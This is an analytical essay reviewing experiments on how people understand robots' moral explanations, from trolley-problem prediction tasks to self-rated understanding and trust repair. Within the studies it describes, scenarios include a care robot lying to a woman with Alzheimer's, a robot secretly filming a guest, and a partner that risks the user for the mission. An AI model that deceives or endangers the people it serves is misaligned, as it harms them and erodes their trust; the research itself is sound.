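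The groups did differ, but Krarup and colleagues did not score any prediction as right or wrong. Scoring requires knowing the correct answers, and the paper formally models the lever case but not the bridge case. The obvious way to model the bridge case is to keep the same values: +5 or −5 for the five people, +1 or −1 for the man on the bridge, and 0 for refraining. The value of pushing, *v*, still has to be set.

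- Utilitarianism: the totals are the same as in the lever case, 4 for pushing and −4 for refraining, so only pushing is permissible. Because the principle adds up facts and not actions, *v* makes no difference.
- Do-no-harm: pushing causes the man's death, which has a negative value, so it is impermissible. If the man refrains, five people die, but no action of his has their deaths as an effect. Refraining is permissible, and *v* again makes no difference.
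- Act-deontology: refraining is permissible because its value is 0. Pushing is permissible if *v* is 0 or higher and impermissible if *v* is negative.

Participants rated four statements, which gives this key:

| Statement about the bridge | Utilitarian | Do-no-harm | Deontological, *v* below 0 | Deontological, *v* = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pushing is ethical | True | False | False | True |
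| Refraining is ethical | False | True | True | True |
| Both are ethical | False | False | False | True |
| Neither is ethical | False | False | False | False |

Nobody told participants what *v* was. The deontological robot's explanation implies that the robot regards some acts as inherently bad and that pulling a lever isn't one of them, but it doesn't indicate whether pushing someone is. Krarup and colleagues suppose that participants inferred that it is. Participants probably did, since most people would call pushing someone bad. But because the robot's judgment was not available, they had to make that inference using their own moral judgment, which they had been instructed to set aside.

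A different designer could have chosen *v* = 0 without contradicting the explanation, by treating pushing, like pulling, as a neutral bodily movement and counting only its effects as bad.

Correct answers also do not always show that a participant understood the robot's principle. In the answer key, the do-no-harm column matches the deontological one with a negative *v*, so a participant could read the do-no-harm explanation, wrongly conclude that this robot considers killing inherently bad, and still get every answer right.

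The last row fits the paper's conclusion least well. No robot in the experiment should condemn both options, yet participants in three of the four other groups thought the robot significantly more likely to do so than utilitarian readers did. Krarup and colleagues count these differences as further support for the claim that explanations work, but the effect is a move towards a wrong answer.

Readers of the contrastive deontological text showed a similar pattern. They read that leaving the lever alone was permissible because "doing nothing is not inherently bad", a reason that applies equally to the bridge. Yet they leaned more towards "neither is ethical" than readers of the shorter text did (p = .07). Krarup and colleagues mention this as one of the most notable signs that contrastive explanations had the stronger influence. If the difference is real, the contrast made understanding slightly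 worse.

Participants may still have mostly got the answer right. The ratings for "neither" could be higher than those of the utilitarian readers and still be low, and the ratings for pushing and refraining moved in the right direction. Perhaps some participants thought the deontological robot was strict in general, or thought that letting five people die was an inherently bad act, which is a respectable moral view but not the robot's.

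### Participants' own moral views

The worry about projection is strongest for the deontological robot, because it permits pulling the lever and (with a negative *v*) forbids the push, and many people hold the same pair of views. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 visitors to a website about moral dilemmas in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*. Averaged across countries, 81% chose to sacrifice one person in the lever case and 51% in the bridge case. So between 30% and 49% would sacrifice the person on the side track but not the man on the bridge. These people could predict the deontological robot's verdicts from their own opinions.

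By the same figures, about half of people accept the push, so projection would often give the utilitarian robot's answer instead. The visitors were not a representative sample. Awad and colleagues estimate that a third of them were young, college-educated men. But the trolley-and-bridge participants were also young (mean age 27), and about two thirds were men.

Other samples gave quite different results. In *Perception of an Uncertain Ethical Reasoning Robot*, Stellmach and Lindner found that 66 of 80 German-speaking participants would not push the man. They asked what participants would do themselves, rather than what a man in a picture should do, which may explain part of the gap. Neither survey shows what participants in the 2022 experiment believed, and Krarup and colleagues do not report those participants' own views. Their questionnaire may even have encouraged projection, since the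 description of each dilemma ended with "What is the right thing to do?"

People do project their own choices onto AI systems, at least when they have no explanation to go on. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025), 300 Americans made nine choices, mostly about money, such as how much of 100 tokens to give to a stranger. They then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a user and earned a bonus if they came close. In all nine problems, their predictions correlated with their own choices. In the 100-token problem, participants who gave 10 more tokens typically predicted that the chatbot would give about 3.5 more. On average, participants gave 27 tokens and predicted 32, while the chatbot, GPT-4o, gave 49.

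A participant's choices in one problem also predicted her expectations of the chatbot in related problems, so she wasn't just repeating a number she remembered. People who had used AI more did not project noticeably less. When He and colleagues asked another 300 people to predict other participants' choices, they found about as much projection as with the chatbot. None of the problems was a life-and-death moral dilemma. But participants projected even though the bonus gave them a reason to think about the chatbot and not themselves, and an instruction to ignore one's own moral judgment is hardly a stronger incentive.

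Random assignment would address part of this worry. Krarup and colleagues write that participants "were assigned" to groups but don't say how. If the assignment was random, the groups started with similar views, so projection alone can't explain why their ratings differed.

Random assignment does not show how accurate any one group would have been without projection. It also does not support the claim by Krarup and colleagues that participants can't have answered from their own moral views, because participants could have relied on those views in at least two ways and still differed between groups.

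One possibility is that the explanation persuaded participants. A participant might read that saving five lives is better than saving one, be convinced, and become more willing to approve of the push herself, then answer from her new opinion. The experiment with ChatGPT's advice suggests that a machine's moral advice can shift people's own judgments of such dilemmas. To rule out persuasion, the researchers would need to know what participants themselves thought about the bridge case after reading the explanation.

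The other is that the explanation affects how much people project. Yang and colleagues have a theory of this. They propose that people start by expecting an AI to decide as they would. When they see an explanation, they compare it with the one they would give themselves. In the mathematical version, a person's belief that the AI reached verdict *c*, after seeing explanation *e*, is proportional to the product of two terms:

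- how likely she thought *c* was before seeing the explanation
- how likely she herself would be to give *e* as an explanation for *c*

Suppose a reader of the bridge case starts out thinking the robot is equally likely to permit or forbid the push. Suppose also that she would be four times as likely to talk about five lives being better than one if she permitted pushing than if she forbade it. The theory then predicts that reading the utilitarian explanation raises her estimate that the robot permits the push from 50% to 80%. The remark about levers not being inherently bad might fit either verdict about equally well, which would leave her estimate near 50%. She uses her own moral reasoning to interpret both explanations, but they still lead her to different predictions.

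In the image experiment, participants without explanations expected the AI to choose the correct label 73% of the time, although it had done so for only 30 of the 89 images. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence of projection, but it is weak evidence by itself because people might expect an image classifier to be accurate. The experiment by He and colleagues doesn't have this problem, since there is no correct amount to give to a stranger and people with different preferences made different predictions.

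The highlighted maps raised accuracy by about 14 percentage points on images the AI had got wrong, and slightly lowered it on the others. If moral explanations behave similarly, they should help most when a robot's verdict differs from the listener's. The trolley-and-bridge experiment can't show whether they do, because it averages over people who agreed with the robot and people who didn't.

### Matching words and numbers

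A participant could also reach the right answer by noticing a resemblance between the explanation and the new dilemma, without using a general rule. The utilitarian explanation compares five saved lives with one, and the description of the bridge case includes the words "killing him to save five".

For a robot that actually counts lives, this shortcut is close to the principle but not identical to it. If a sandbag on the bridge would also stop the trolley, the utilitarian robot would forbid the push under the formal definition, because all six people could survive. A participant who had only matched "five against one" would still expect the robot to permit the push.

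The do-no-harm explanation is almost as easy to match to the bridge case. Its objection is that the man's action causes a death, and his action on the bridge plainly would too. The deontological explanation is about a lever, which the bridge case doesn't have, so its readers had to make the longest inference. But they were also the most likely to find the answer in their own moral views. Their ratings are therefore hard to interpret, though for a different reason than the utilitarian readers' ratings.

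Matching also complicates any comparison between contrastive and non-contrastive explanations. A contrastive explanation is roughly twice as long and includes a second verdict and a second reason, so there is more to match. If contrastive explanations had done clearly better, the cause could have been the contrast itself, the additional verdict, the additional reason, or just more time spent reading about the robot.

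### What people infer from a single example

Participants saw one example of the robot's judgment and had to infer the rule behind it. Psychological research on how people infer ordinary social rules suggests that they bring strong expectations to the task.

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, explain some of these expectations by the size principle, an idea from research on how people learn words. Suppose a box contains tickets numbered either 1 to 10 or 1 to 100. If the first three tickets drawn (each put back after the draw) are 7, 2 and 9, the smaller range is much more likely, because it makes those draws 10³ = 1,000 times as probable. In the same way, a rule against causing an outcome covers less than a rule against causing *or allowing* it. If every violation a learner hears about is a case of causing, she has reason to prefer the narrower rule.

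The blog post *Learning social rules* (2016) summarises the experiments, in which participants learned a rule from examples where somebody's action caused a forbidden outcome. They extended the rule to other actions and outcomes of the same form, but not to people who had failed to prevent such an outcome.

Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, point out that one example was enough for people to infer the narrow rule. That is surprising if the size principle is the full explanation. If the broad rule covered twice as many acts as the narrow one, a single example would favour the narrow rule by only two to one. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people have noticed that most rules concern what one does, not what one allows, and expect new rules to be similar. In support, they found that participants who had first learned three rules against allowing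 an outcome were more likely to think that the next rule was of that kind too.

The do-no-harm robot forbids causing deaths but permits letting them happen, which is the distinction people expect. Someone told only that it forbids pulling the lever may well assume this distinction and correctly predict both of its verdicts on the bridge. A group given only the verdict might therefore have done about as well as the group also given the reason. The utilitarian robot violates the expectation because it forbids standing by when acting would save more people, so people probably learn more from its reason.

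People also draw inferences from the form of a verdict. In *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, Gaus and Nichols (2017) taught people a few rules and then asked about an action that the rules did not mention. People who had learned prohibitions tended to infer that everything else was allowed. One participant, who had learned rules about which barns certain mice could enter, reasoned that if the green barn were off limits, "there would be a rule specifying that". People who had learned permissions tended more towards the opposite inference, although in two of the studies their answers did not differ significantly from chance.

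In the non-contrastive texts, the do-no-harm robot states a prohibition and the other two state permissions. If people reason about robots as they do about mice and barns, readers of the prohibition would assume that refraining is fine, while readers of the permissions would be less sure. Do-no-harm readers did rate refraining higher than utilitarian readers did, but this reasoning would predict that difference even if everyone ignored the reasons given after "because". Again, only the comparison between the two non-contrastive permissions avoids this problem.

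There is also some evidence that people infer a speaker's values from the kind of explanation she gives. In *Ethical Explanations*, Lewry and Lombrozo told 513 adults about a person who predicted, for example, that the death penalty would become illegal. The person's reason was either that the death penalty is morally wrong or that social and economic pressures would change the law. Participants rated the person's view of the practice from 1 (definitely believes it is wrong) to 5 (definitely believes it is right). The average rating was 1.30 after the moral reason and 2.34 after the social and economic one.

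Participants also thought that the person who gave the moral reason was more likely to believe in objective moral truths, but the averages were only 3.85 and 3.57 on a five-point scale. So they readily picked up the opinion the explanation expressed but learned much less about the general outlook behind it. The participants' own views on the issue did not change these results, which weakly suggests that they were not projecting those views onto the speaker. The speakers were human, though, and people listening to a robot might make different assumptions. An ethical principle is more general than an opinion about one practice, but closer to the stated reason than a belief about the nature of morality, so it lies somewhere between the two things Lewry and Lombrozo measured.

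### People who already know the dilemma

The trolley problem is famous, and many people who have heard of it also know the standard lesson that utilitarians would push the man off the bridge and deontologists would not. A participant who knew this could read the phrase "inherently bad", recognise it as deontological, and recall what deontologists are supposed to think about the bridge. The explanation would have helped her by identifying a principle she already knew, which does not show what a listener without that background would learn.

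In an earlier pilot study, Stellmach and Lindner showed 80 participants a video in which HERA's talking robot head, Immanuel, described the bridge dilemma and announced that it would push the man. The robot spoke confidently in one version, while in the other it hesitated, looked around and added phrases such as "I think". The researchers measured how much participants blamed the robot, not how well they understood it. Participants blamed the hesitant robot more, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .052).

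Of the 80 participants, 27 had heard of trolley problems. When the researchers excluded them, the difference became significant (p = .029), with a median blame rating of 5 for the hesitant robot and 3.5 for the confident one. Stellmach and Lindner suggest that people who knew the dilemma had already made up their minds and listened less carefully. The evidence for this is weak, because the researchers decided on the exclusion after seeing the first result and did not test directly whether people who knew the dilemma responded differently from those who didn't. A change in p from .052 to .029 could easily be noise.

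Still, if a third of an ordinary German-speaking sample knew the problem, a similar share of the 2022 participants may have known it. Krarup and colleagues report asking participants for their age and gender, but not whether they had met the dilemma before, so we can't tell from their results how much of the successful transfer came from people who had learned the answer before the study.

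## Two studies that asked people whether they understood

Krarup and colleagues asked participants to predict something the robot had not yet judged. In two other experiments, robots explained decisions that followed social or moral rules, and participants rated how much they agreed with the sentence "I understand how the robot makes decisions". People who heard proper reasons agreed much more than people who didn't, but it is hard to tell what they were agreeing to.

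### A robot that goes shopping

*Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that lets a robot answer questions about its choices. The robot's answers are justifications, which name the norm or value an action upheld and not only the action's cause.

In their test case, a user sends the robot to a shop that sells a pair of glasses and a watch. The user wants both, but the robot has enough money for only one. It is physically able to walk out with the other without paying. It has two rules:

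- Do not leave the shop holding anything you have not bought.
- Leave the shop holding as many things as possible.

The rule against stealing has the higher priority. For each plan, the robot counts how many objects violate each rule. It compares the plans by number of thefts and uses the number of missing items only to break ties.

| Plan | Items stolen | Items missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buy one item and leave | 0 | 1 |
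| Leave with nothing | 0 | 2 |
| Buy one item and steal the other | 1 | 0 |
| Steal both | 2 | 0 |

So the robot buys one item. It picks the glasses, but the watch would have been just as good.

Afterwards the user questions the robot. When she asks which rules it broke, it answers, "I did not leave the store while holding the watch." When she asks why it didn't leave with everything, it replies that it could have, but that doing so would have broken more important rules. She can then ask how it would have done it, and the robot answers that it would have picked up both items and paid only for the watch. She can also ask why that would have been worse, and it answers that leaving with glasses it hasn't bought is worse than leaving without the watch.

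Kasenberg and colleagues compared three versions of these conversations. The full version was the program's real output. For the vague version, they hand-wrote short answers that mentioned rules without stating any. The clumsy version had the same content as the full one, but the program inserted nearly literal translations of its logical formulas into stock sentences.

| Version | Why the robot did not take everything | How it words the rule against stealing |
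| --- | --- | --- |
| Full | It could have, "but that would have broken more important rules" | It would have left "while holding the glasses which I had not bought" |
| Vague | "The alternative would have broken more important rules" | It never states the rule |
| Clumsy | Same answer as the full version, with a translated formula in the middle | "always not leave the store and holding thing and not bought thing" |

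The researchers recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and lost one person's data to a technical fault. The remaining 89 people read five transcripts each and rated three statements about every transcript, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The published statistics imply that each person read all five in the same version, which would mean about 30 people per version.

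| Statement | F(2, 86) | Partial eta squared | Full against vague | Full against clumsy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I understand what the robot is trying to communicate" | 14.26 | .25 | p < .001 | p < .001 |
| "I understand how the robot makes decisions" | 16.82 | .28 | p = .001 | p < .001 |
| "I trust this robot's ability to obey norms in a principled way" | 5.70 | .12 | p = .060 | p = .004 |

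The full version got the highest ratings on all three statements, although its advantage over the vague version on trust was not quite statistically significant. For the statement about decisions, the version a person read accounts for about 28% of the variation in ratings, a large effect. Kasenberg and colleagues call this rating a measure of the participant's mental model, but it measures only whether participants felt they had one, because they did not have to predict what the robot would do in another shop.

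### Same rules, clumsier words

The two versions that scored badly make the most informative comparison. Readers of the clumsy version learned the robot's rules, what it could have done instead and why that would have been worse, while readers of the vague version learned almost none of this. If the ratings depended mainly on content, the clumsy version should have scored clearly higher, but Kasenberg and colleagues found no significant difference between the two on any of the three statements.

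If anything, the clumsy version seems to have done worse than the vague one. On both decisions and trust, the full version beat the clumsy version with smaller p values than it beat the vague version, and with groups of similar size a smaller p value means a bigger gap. This is a guess, because the paper gives no group averages. With about 30 people per version, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, so the clumsy version could have been moderately better or moderately worse than the vague one.

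The ratings may track fluency, or how easily the text reads. People might use that ease to judge how well they have understood. There is a parallel in education. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) describes a classroom study by Deslauriers and colleagues in which students learned more from active exercises than from a passive lecture but felt they had learned less. Deslauriers and colleagues think the students mistook the extra effort for a lack of progress.

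The similar pattern across the three statements also fits this reading. The statements covered quite different things (what the robot is trying to communicate, how it decides and whether it can obey norms), but the full version scored highest on all three, as it would if people were mostly reporting one general impression. In the line-chart experiment by Baer and colleagues, participants' ratings of five statements about the explanations correlated strongly with one another (.65 to .83) but weakly with how well the participants predicted the AI's decisions (.24 at most).

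The other interpretation is that the clumsy wording stopped people from understanding. The program's formula for the rule against stealing uses brackets to group leaving the store, holding something and not having bought it into a single combination to avoid. The clumsy English drops the brackets, so it conveys the same rule only to readers who can work out where they belong. Other readers could easily take "always not leave the store and holding thing and not bought thing" as three separate orders: stay in the store, hold the thing and don't buy it. Anyone who read the sentence this way and then disagreed that she understood the robot's decisions was answering accurately.

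I would expect both readings to be partly true, but the report should not lean on that guess.

 

*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people can use rules written in a similar kind of logic. Its 62 participants, some of them experts, judged whether a set of rules would guarantee that a team won a simple game of capture the flag. The rules appeared as a raw formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. Participants chose among three answers and were right 45% of the time, and the format made no detectable difference. This is weak evidence that wording matters little for real understanding, because the English text was a clumsy, fairly literal translation and the study did not compare it with fluent English.

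Their more useful finding here is that participants were about equally confident in their wrong and right answers (a difference of 0.09 standard deviations). Siu and colleagues also found that none of 25 papers claiming such rules were easy for people to interpret had tested the claim on anyone but the authors. Asking 89 people whether they understood is an improvement on that.

A few questions about new cases, such as what the robot would do if it had no money or enough for both items, would have helped to separate the two interpretations. If readers of the clumsy version had answered as well as readers of the full one, their low ratings would have reflected fluency. If they had done worse, the wording had probably made the explanation harder to understand. The questions would need to be chosen carefully, because most people expect a robot not to steal and could answer the easy ones correctly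 without reading anything.

Even the full version leaves out the important fact that the robot treats a theft as worse than any number of missing items. It would refuse to steal one gift card even if the card would let it pay for ten other things its user wants. A robot that counted a theft as only three times as bad as a missing item would take the card, yet it could have given the same answers about the glasses and the watch. A participant who strongly agreed that she understood how the robot makes decisions could not have known which of these robots she was reading about.

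### A robot that refuses commands

Wen, Han and Williams (2022), in *Teacher, Teammate, Subordinate, Friend*, reused the statement about decisions word for word. They called the result "understanding confidence", a more accurate name than "mental model". They were interested in Confucian role ethics, which derives moral obligations from people's roles and relationships, and wanted to know how people respond when a robot appeals to its role.

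They filmed a robot refusing four commands, each in four ways. In one scenario, a student taking an exam asks for the answer to question 7. The robot replies in one of these ways:

- No reason: "I cannot give you the answer."
- Contextual reason: it should not give her the answer while she is taking an exam.
- Role-based reason: she is its student, and "a good teacher should not give their student answers".
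- Both: a good teacher should not give a student answers while the student is taking an exam.

Each of the 120 participants watched four videos, each with a different scenario and a different kind of refusal. They could therefore compare refusals, unlike readers in the shopping robot study, who apparently saw only one version. The table shows average agreement with "I understand how the robot makes decisions", converted to a scale from 0 to 100. Each average for a single scenario comes from 28 to 32 people, and the bottom row combines all four scenarios.

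| Robot's role and the command | No reason | Contextual | Role-based | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subordinate: tell Riley to take out the trash | 48 | 53 | 79 | 71 |
| Teacher: give an exam answer | 47 | 78 | 62 | 77 |
| Teammate: bring Sam's toolbox | 34 | 68 | 65 | 71 |
| Friend: hide a meeting from Alex | 54 | 73 | 75 | 77 |
| All four | 46 | 69 | 70 | 74 |

Any reason was much better than none. Wen and colleagues measure the strength of the evidence with a Bayes factor, which compares how well two models predict the data. The ratings were about 45 billion times more likely under models that included the kind of refusal as a variable than under models that didn't.

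The evidence for this result is overwhelming, but the result is fairly unsurprising. "I cannot give you the answer" could mean that the robot doesn't know the answer, lacks the necessary function or objects to cheating. People who have heard only this sentence should not claim to understand how the robot makes decisions, and on average they didn't. The result shows that participants noticed whether the robot had given a reason, but not whether they could use the reason or whether an uninformative reason would have had the same effect.

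The differences between roles are less certain. The overall test of whether the effect of a reason depended on the robot's role was inconclusive (a Bayes factor of 0.78, very slightly against a dependence), so the comparisons within each scenario are suggestive at best. Each role also appeared in only one scenario, so a difference between the teacher and the friend could equally be due to their scenarios, one about exams and the other about secret meetings.

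The clearest contrast is in the office, where the contextual reason scored only 53 and the role-based reason 79. The contextual reason was that the robot was in the workplace and should not give Riley commands there. Wen and colleagues point out that this is unconvincing to anyone who doesn't know that Riley is the robot's supervisor, and participants rated it hardly better than no reason. So self-ratings depend partly on an explanation's content, at least when something is conspicuously missing.

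### What a reason leaves out

In the exam scenario, understanding confidence was lower for the role-based reason (62) than for the contextual reason (78). Wen and colleagues don't report clear evidence for this gap, but they do for a similar gap in how reliable the robot seemed. They suggest two causes. People who don't hear about the exam may think the robot is just being unhelpful. Or they may ask themselves what would have changed its answer. If the robot refuses because a good *teacher* should not give answers, it might give them in another role. Wen and colleagues consider this a bad message, since helping a student to cheat could be wrong whatever one's role.

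A prediction task could show whether anybody drew this conclusion, which a self-rating can't. Participants would say what the robot would do if it were, for example, a fellow student in the same exam.

Scoring their answers would be tricky. The norm that Wen and colleagues print for this case forbids giving answers to a student when she is taking an exam and the robot is her teacher. The program treats an action as forbidden only if it finds a norm that matches the situation, so a robot with this norm and no others would not treat helping a fellow student cheat as forbidden. Someone who predicted that the robot would help would be correct, even though the robot's judgment about cheating would be wrong.

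The next table shows what people would expect if they took each reason literally and assumed it was complete. The last column shows what a robot with only the printed norm would do.

| Situation | After the contextual reason | After the role-based reason | After both | Robot with this one norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher, during an exam | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Teacher, no exam | Help | Refuse | Help | Help |
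| Fellow student, during an exam | Refuse | Help | Help | Help |

Only the combined reason leads to the right prediction in every row, yet participants were no more confident after hearing it than after hearing the contextual reason alone (77 and 78). The contextual reason leaves out the robot's role in both the exam room and the office, but in the exam room this doesn't raise an obvious question, because people already know why one shouldn't hand out answers during an exam. They may not notice a gap that they can fill with their own moral views.

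This fits a finding about explanations of machine-learning models. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants found explanations easiest to understand when they had a good grasp of the information given but a poor grasp of what was left unspecified. If robots' reasons work the same way, a high self-rating may mean that a person has understood the sentence but hasn't thought about its limits.

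*Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes a related experiment on which refusals people prefer when a robot has both moral and physical reasons to refuse a command. Giving only one reason could mislead people. They may think that a robot that mentions only its weak arms would be willing to do wrong if it got stronger ones, or that a robot that mentions only morality is physically able to carry out the command.

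The 97 participants watched a person tell a small robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman. The cup was empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. After each of three such requests, participants chose the refusal they liked best.

| Preferred refusal | Choices out of 291 |
| --- | --- |
| Moral reason only | 132 |
| Moral and physical reasons | 126 |
| No reason | 20 |
| Physical reason only | 13 |

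89% of the choices included the moral reason, and neither the contents of the cup nor the difficulty of the action changed the pattern. The even split over the physical reason may partly reflect the design, because Hanson and colleagues had told participants in advance what the robot could and couldn't do. Some of those who wanted both reasons said that the physical one would help users learn the robot's limits, but the experiment measured what people want a robot to say and did not test whether it helps them understand the robot. People could want a moral reason because it is polite, humane or good for the person who gave the command.

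### When feeling and ability come apart

Psychologists have long known that people overestimate how well they understand things. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises Rozenblit and Keil's classic work on this effect, which they called the illusion of explanatory depth. People think they know how a bicycle or a zipper works, but they become much less confident when they have to explain it in detail.

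The same seems to happen with explanations of AI. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes an experiment in which people consistently rated their understanding lower once they had to apply it. Participants in the shopping and refusal studies never had to apply their understanding, so their ratings were probably too high.

If everyone overrates their understanding by one point, the differences between groups stay the same. Overrating distorts the comparisons only if some explanations inflate the ratings more than others do, and several recent experiments suggest that this happens.

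*Beyond Satisfaction* compared informative explanations with hollow ones that told people nothing new. The 189 participants practised choosing the age at which hypothetical Americans should claim their retirement benefits, then did ten more cases without help. Those who had read informative explanations made smaller errors than those who had read hollow ones (p = .0025), and hollow explanations had no detectable benefit over no explanation. Yet participants found both kinds equally satisfying. The study measured skill at the task and satisfaction, which are not quite the same as the ability to predict the AI and self-rated understanding, respectively.

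The shopping robot's vague answers also had little content, and readers did rate them lower. Perhaps this was only because the answers were too curt, such as "The assumption of the question is false". Readers might not have marked down a longer, friendlier answer with equally little content.

Baer and colleagues asked about understanding more directly. When the highlighting on their line charts was fully accurate, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, and on average participants correctly predicted 69% of its decisions. When the highlighting was only 55% accurate, they correctly predicted 53%, barely better than chance, but 37% still said they understood. The ratings fell, so they contain some information, but they would be a poor way to find out that an explanation had stopped working.

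Schuff and colleagues found that how well people feel they can predict a system and how well they actually predict it can depend on entirely different things. Their 200 participants saw how a simple program had classified 20 short restaurant reviews as positive or negative, and then predicted its answers for new ones. They also rated six statements such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give". People who saw the importance of each word as a heatmap felt better able to predict the program than people who saw it as a bar chart, but their predictions were no better. When the researchers added random noise to the program's decisions, participants' predictions got worse, but they felt just as able to predict it. The correlation between felt and actual ability was .05.

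A more complicated analysis that accounted for trust and other factors did link a stronger feeling of predictability to somewhat better predictions, so the feeling may have some value. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* mentions a study that found the opposite mismatch, in which showing people the inside of a model improved their tested understanding but had no significant effect on how well they thought they understood it.

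Using a single statement may be part of the problem. Schuff and colleagues point out that researchers who ask one improvised question can't estimate how closely the answers track what they want to measure, whereas those who ask several can at least check whether the answers agree. Asking several would measure the feeling of understanding better, but it still wouldn't measure ability. Answers to the five statements that Baer and colleagues used agreed very well.

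Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, studied counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for the AI to give a different answer. They note that such explanations seem to do consistently well in self-ratings, but several studies that tested understanding found no improvement. In their experiment, 236 people estimated house prices with the help of an AI. One type of counterfactual explanation, which gave ranges of values, improved people's estimates while it was on the screen. But when participants later had to predict the AI's estimates for new houses without help, no group did significantly better than the one that saw no explanations. The shopping robot's account of how it could have stolen the glasses is also a counterfactual explanation, and readers liked it, but it is unknown whether it would have helped them predict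 the robot's choices in another shop.

Researchers continue to use self-ratings as their main outcome. For instance, *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) examined how explanations written by language models affect "perceived understanding" and "perceived trust", terms that at least make clear that the study measures participants' own judgments.

Self-ratings may be especially unreliable in ethics. Schuff and colleagues suspect that their participants failed to notice the noise because they had their own opinions about whether a review was positive, and mistook these for knowledge of the program. In an earlier experiment with made-up shapes, about which participants had no opinions, ratings on the same six statements did differ between groups that should have differed. People already have opinions about theft and cheating, as they do about restaurant reviews, so a person may feel that she understands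 why the robot didn't steal the watch mainly because she understands her own reasons for not stealing.

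## Studies that measured blame, trust and reliance

Many experiments on robots that explain morally questionable acts ask participants how much they blame the robot, how far they trust it, or whether they would use it. Researchers ask these questions partly because they are convenient. Some of the robots exist only as a paragraph of text, and participants can say whether they trust such a robot, but there is no program to provide the correct answers that a prediction task needs. Some researchers are also more interested in whether people will accept robots as carers or colleagues than in what people know about them.

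These researchers value understanding as one route to trust. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), the roboticist Alan Winfield imagines an elderly woman who asks her care robot why it just did something, or what it would do if she fell down. The answers help her predict what the robot will do. If it keeps behaving as she expects, she may come to trust it, but Winfield doubts that her trust would have much to do with whether the robot behaves ethically.

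A trust rating is not a reliable stand-in for understanding. People can trust a robot because they understand it, but they can also trust it because it sounds considerate, or distrust it because they know exactly what it will do next.

### Justifications under moral disagreement

The preprint *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments with 3,596 participants in total. They involve norm conflicts, where a robot can follow one norm only by violating another, so some people will disapprove whatever it does. The experiments compare justifications, which name the norm or value the robot upheld, with explanations that don't name one.

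A story in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (Rosero, Dula and colleagues, 2024) helps show the difference between an explanation and a justification. A home robot looks after Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease. Her husband died about three years ago, but when she asks when he will be home, the robot tells her that he will be home soon. If Maria's daughter asked the robot why it lied, it could merely explain the lie by saying that Maria would otherwise have kept asking, or it could justify the lie by saying that the truth would have hurt Maria and that sparing her pain mattered more than honesty.

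The preprint's main result is that justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than mere explanations did, even when participants disagreed with what the robot had done. The researchers conclude that people blame a robot for the particular act but still credit it with a general ability to make trustworthy decisions. Brown University psychologist Bertram Malle also lists this among the major results of trust studies in his slides, *Could Generative Language Models Have Moral Trustworthiness?*, and extends it to human agents.

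The result is probably not due to chance, since the later experiments replicated it. But the experiments averaged about 1,200 participants each, and a comparison between two groups of 600 would usually detect a difference as small as 0.16 standard deviations. A benefit that small might be statistically significant but make little difference to how Maria's daughter feels about the robot.

The daughter could have the mixed reaction the researchers describe. She might think her mother has a right to the truth and still be relieved that the robot was trying to spare her mother pain. She could also infer from the justification that this robot ranks avoiding distress above honesty, so she might expect it to lie about the death of the family dog, too.

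The ratings can't show whether participants made that kind of inference. They do suggest that participants noticed some difference between a reason that names a norm and one that doesn't, and didn't simply prefer any reason to none. But a participant could conclude that the robot has principles without working out what they are.

People may supply a justifying norm themselves when a robot gives none. Rosero and colleagues asked 498 people to read one of three stories about a deceptive robot and say how they would justify what it did. In one story, the robot lies to a woman named Maria without giving a reason. Most participants offered one, such as keeping her calm or sparing her harm, but they were drawing on their own moral knowledge, and nothing in the story established the robot's actual reason. In another story, a robot housekeeper secretly records video of a guest in a holiday rental.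 Some participants suggested security or quality control as a justification, but more said that nothing could justify it. Rosero and colleagues propose having the robot itself give people weaker and stronger justifications, which would help show how much the content matters.

A robot's stated reasons have not mattered in every experiment. In *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots’ (Im)Moral Behaviors*, a robot explained morally ambiguous behaviour in terms of what was good, logical or normal, or what would benefit itself or others. These framings made no significant difference when participants watched the robot on video, and little when it was in the room with them. This may be because calling behaviour good or logical doesn't identify a norm that outweighed the one the robot broke.

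### A mistake or a choice

Justifying an act means admitting that it was deliberate, which can have a downside. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) studied participants on a simulated military mission. A virtual human or robot partner led the way and was supposed to warn of danger. After the participant ran into a hazard, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk because it put the mission first.

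The researchers repeatedly measured three aspects of perceived trustworthiness:

- Ability: the partner has the skills for the task.
- Benevolence: its intentions and priorities match the participant's own, and it cares about the participant's welfare.
- Integrity: it follows principles that the participant finds acceptable.

Explaining that the partner had made an error repaired all three, while explaining that it had made a choice repaired only perceived ability. This held for both human and robot partners.

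The choice explanation states a priority. If a participant believes this explanation, she can predict that the partner will take a similar risk again, which gives her a good reason to rate its benevolence low. So the low rating might be a sign that she understood the explanation. The error explanation implies only that the partner would have avoided the danger if it had detected it. That is reassuring, but it doesn't indicate what the partner would do if avoiding danger meant arriving late.

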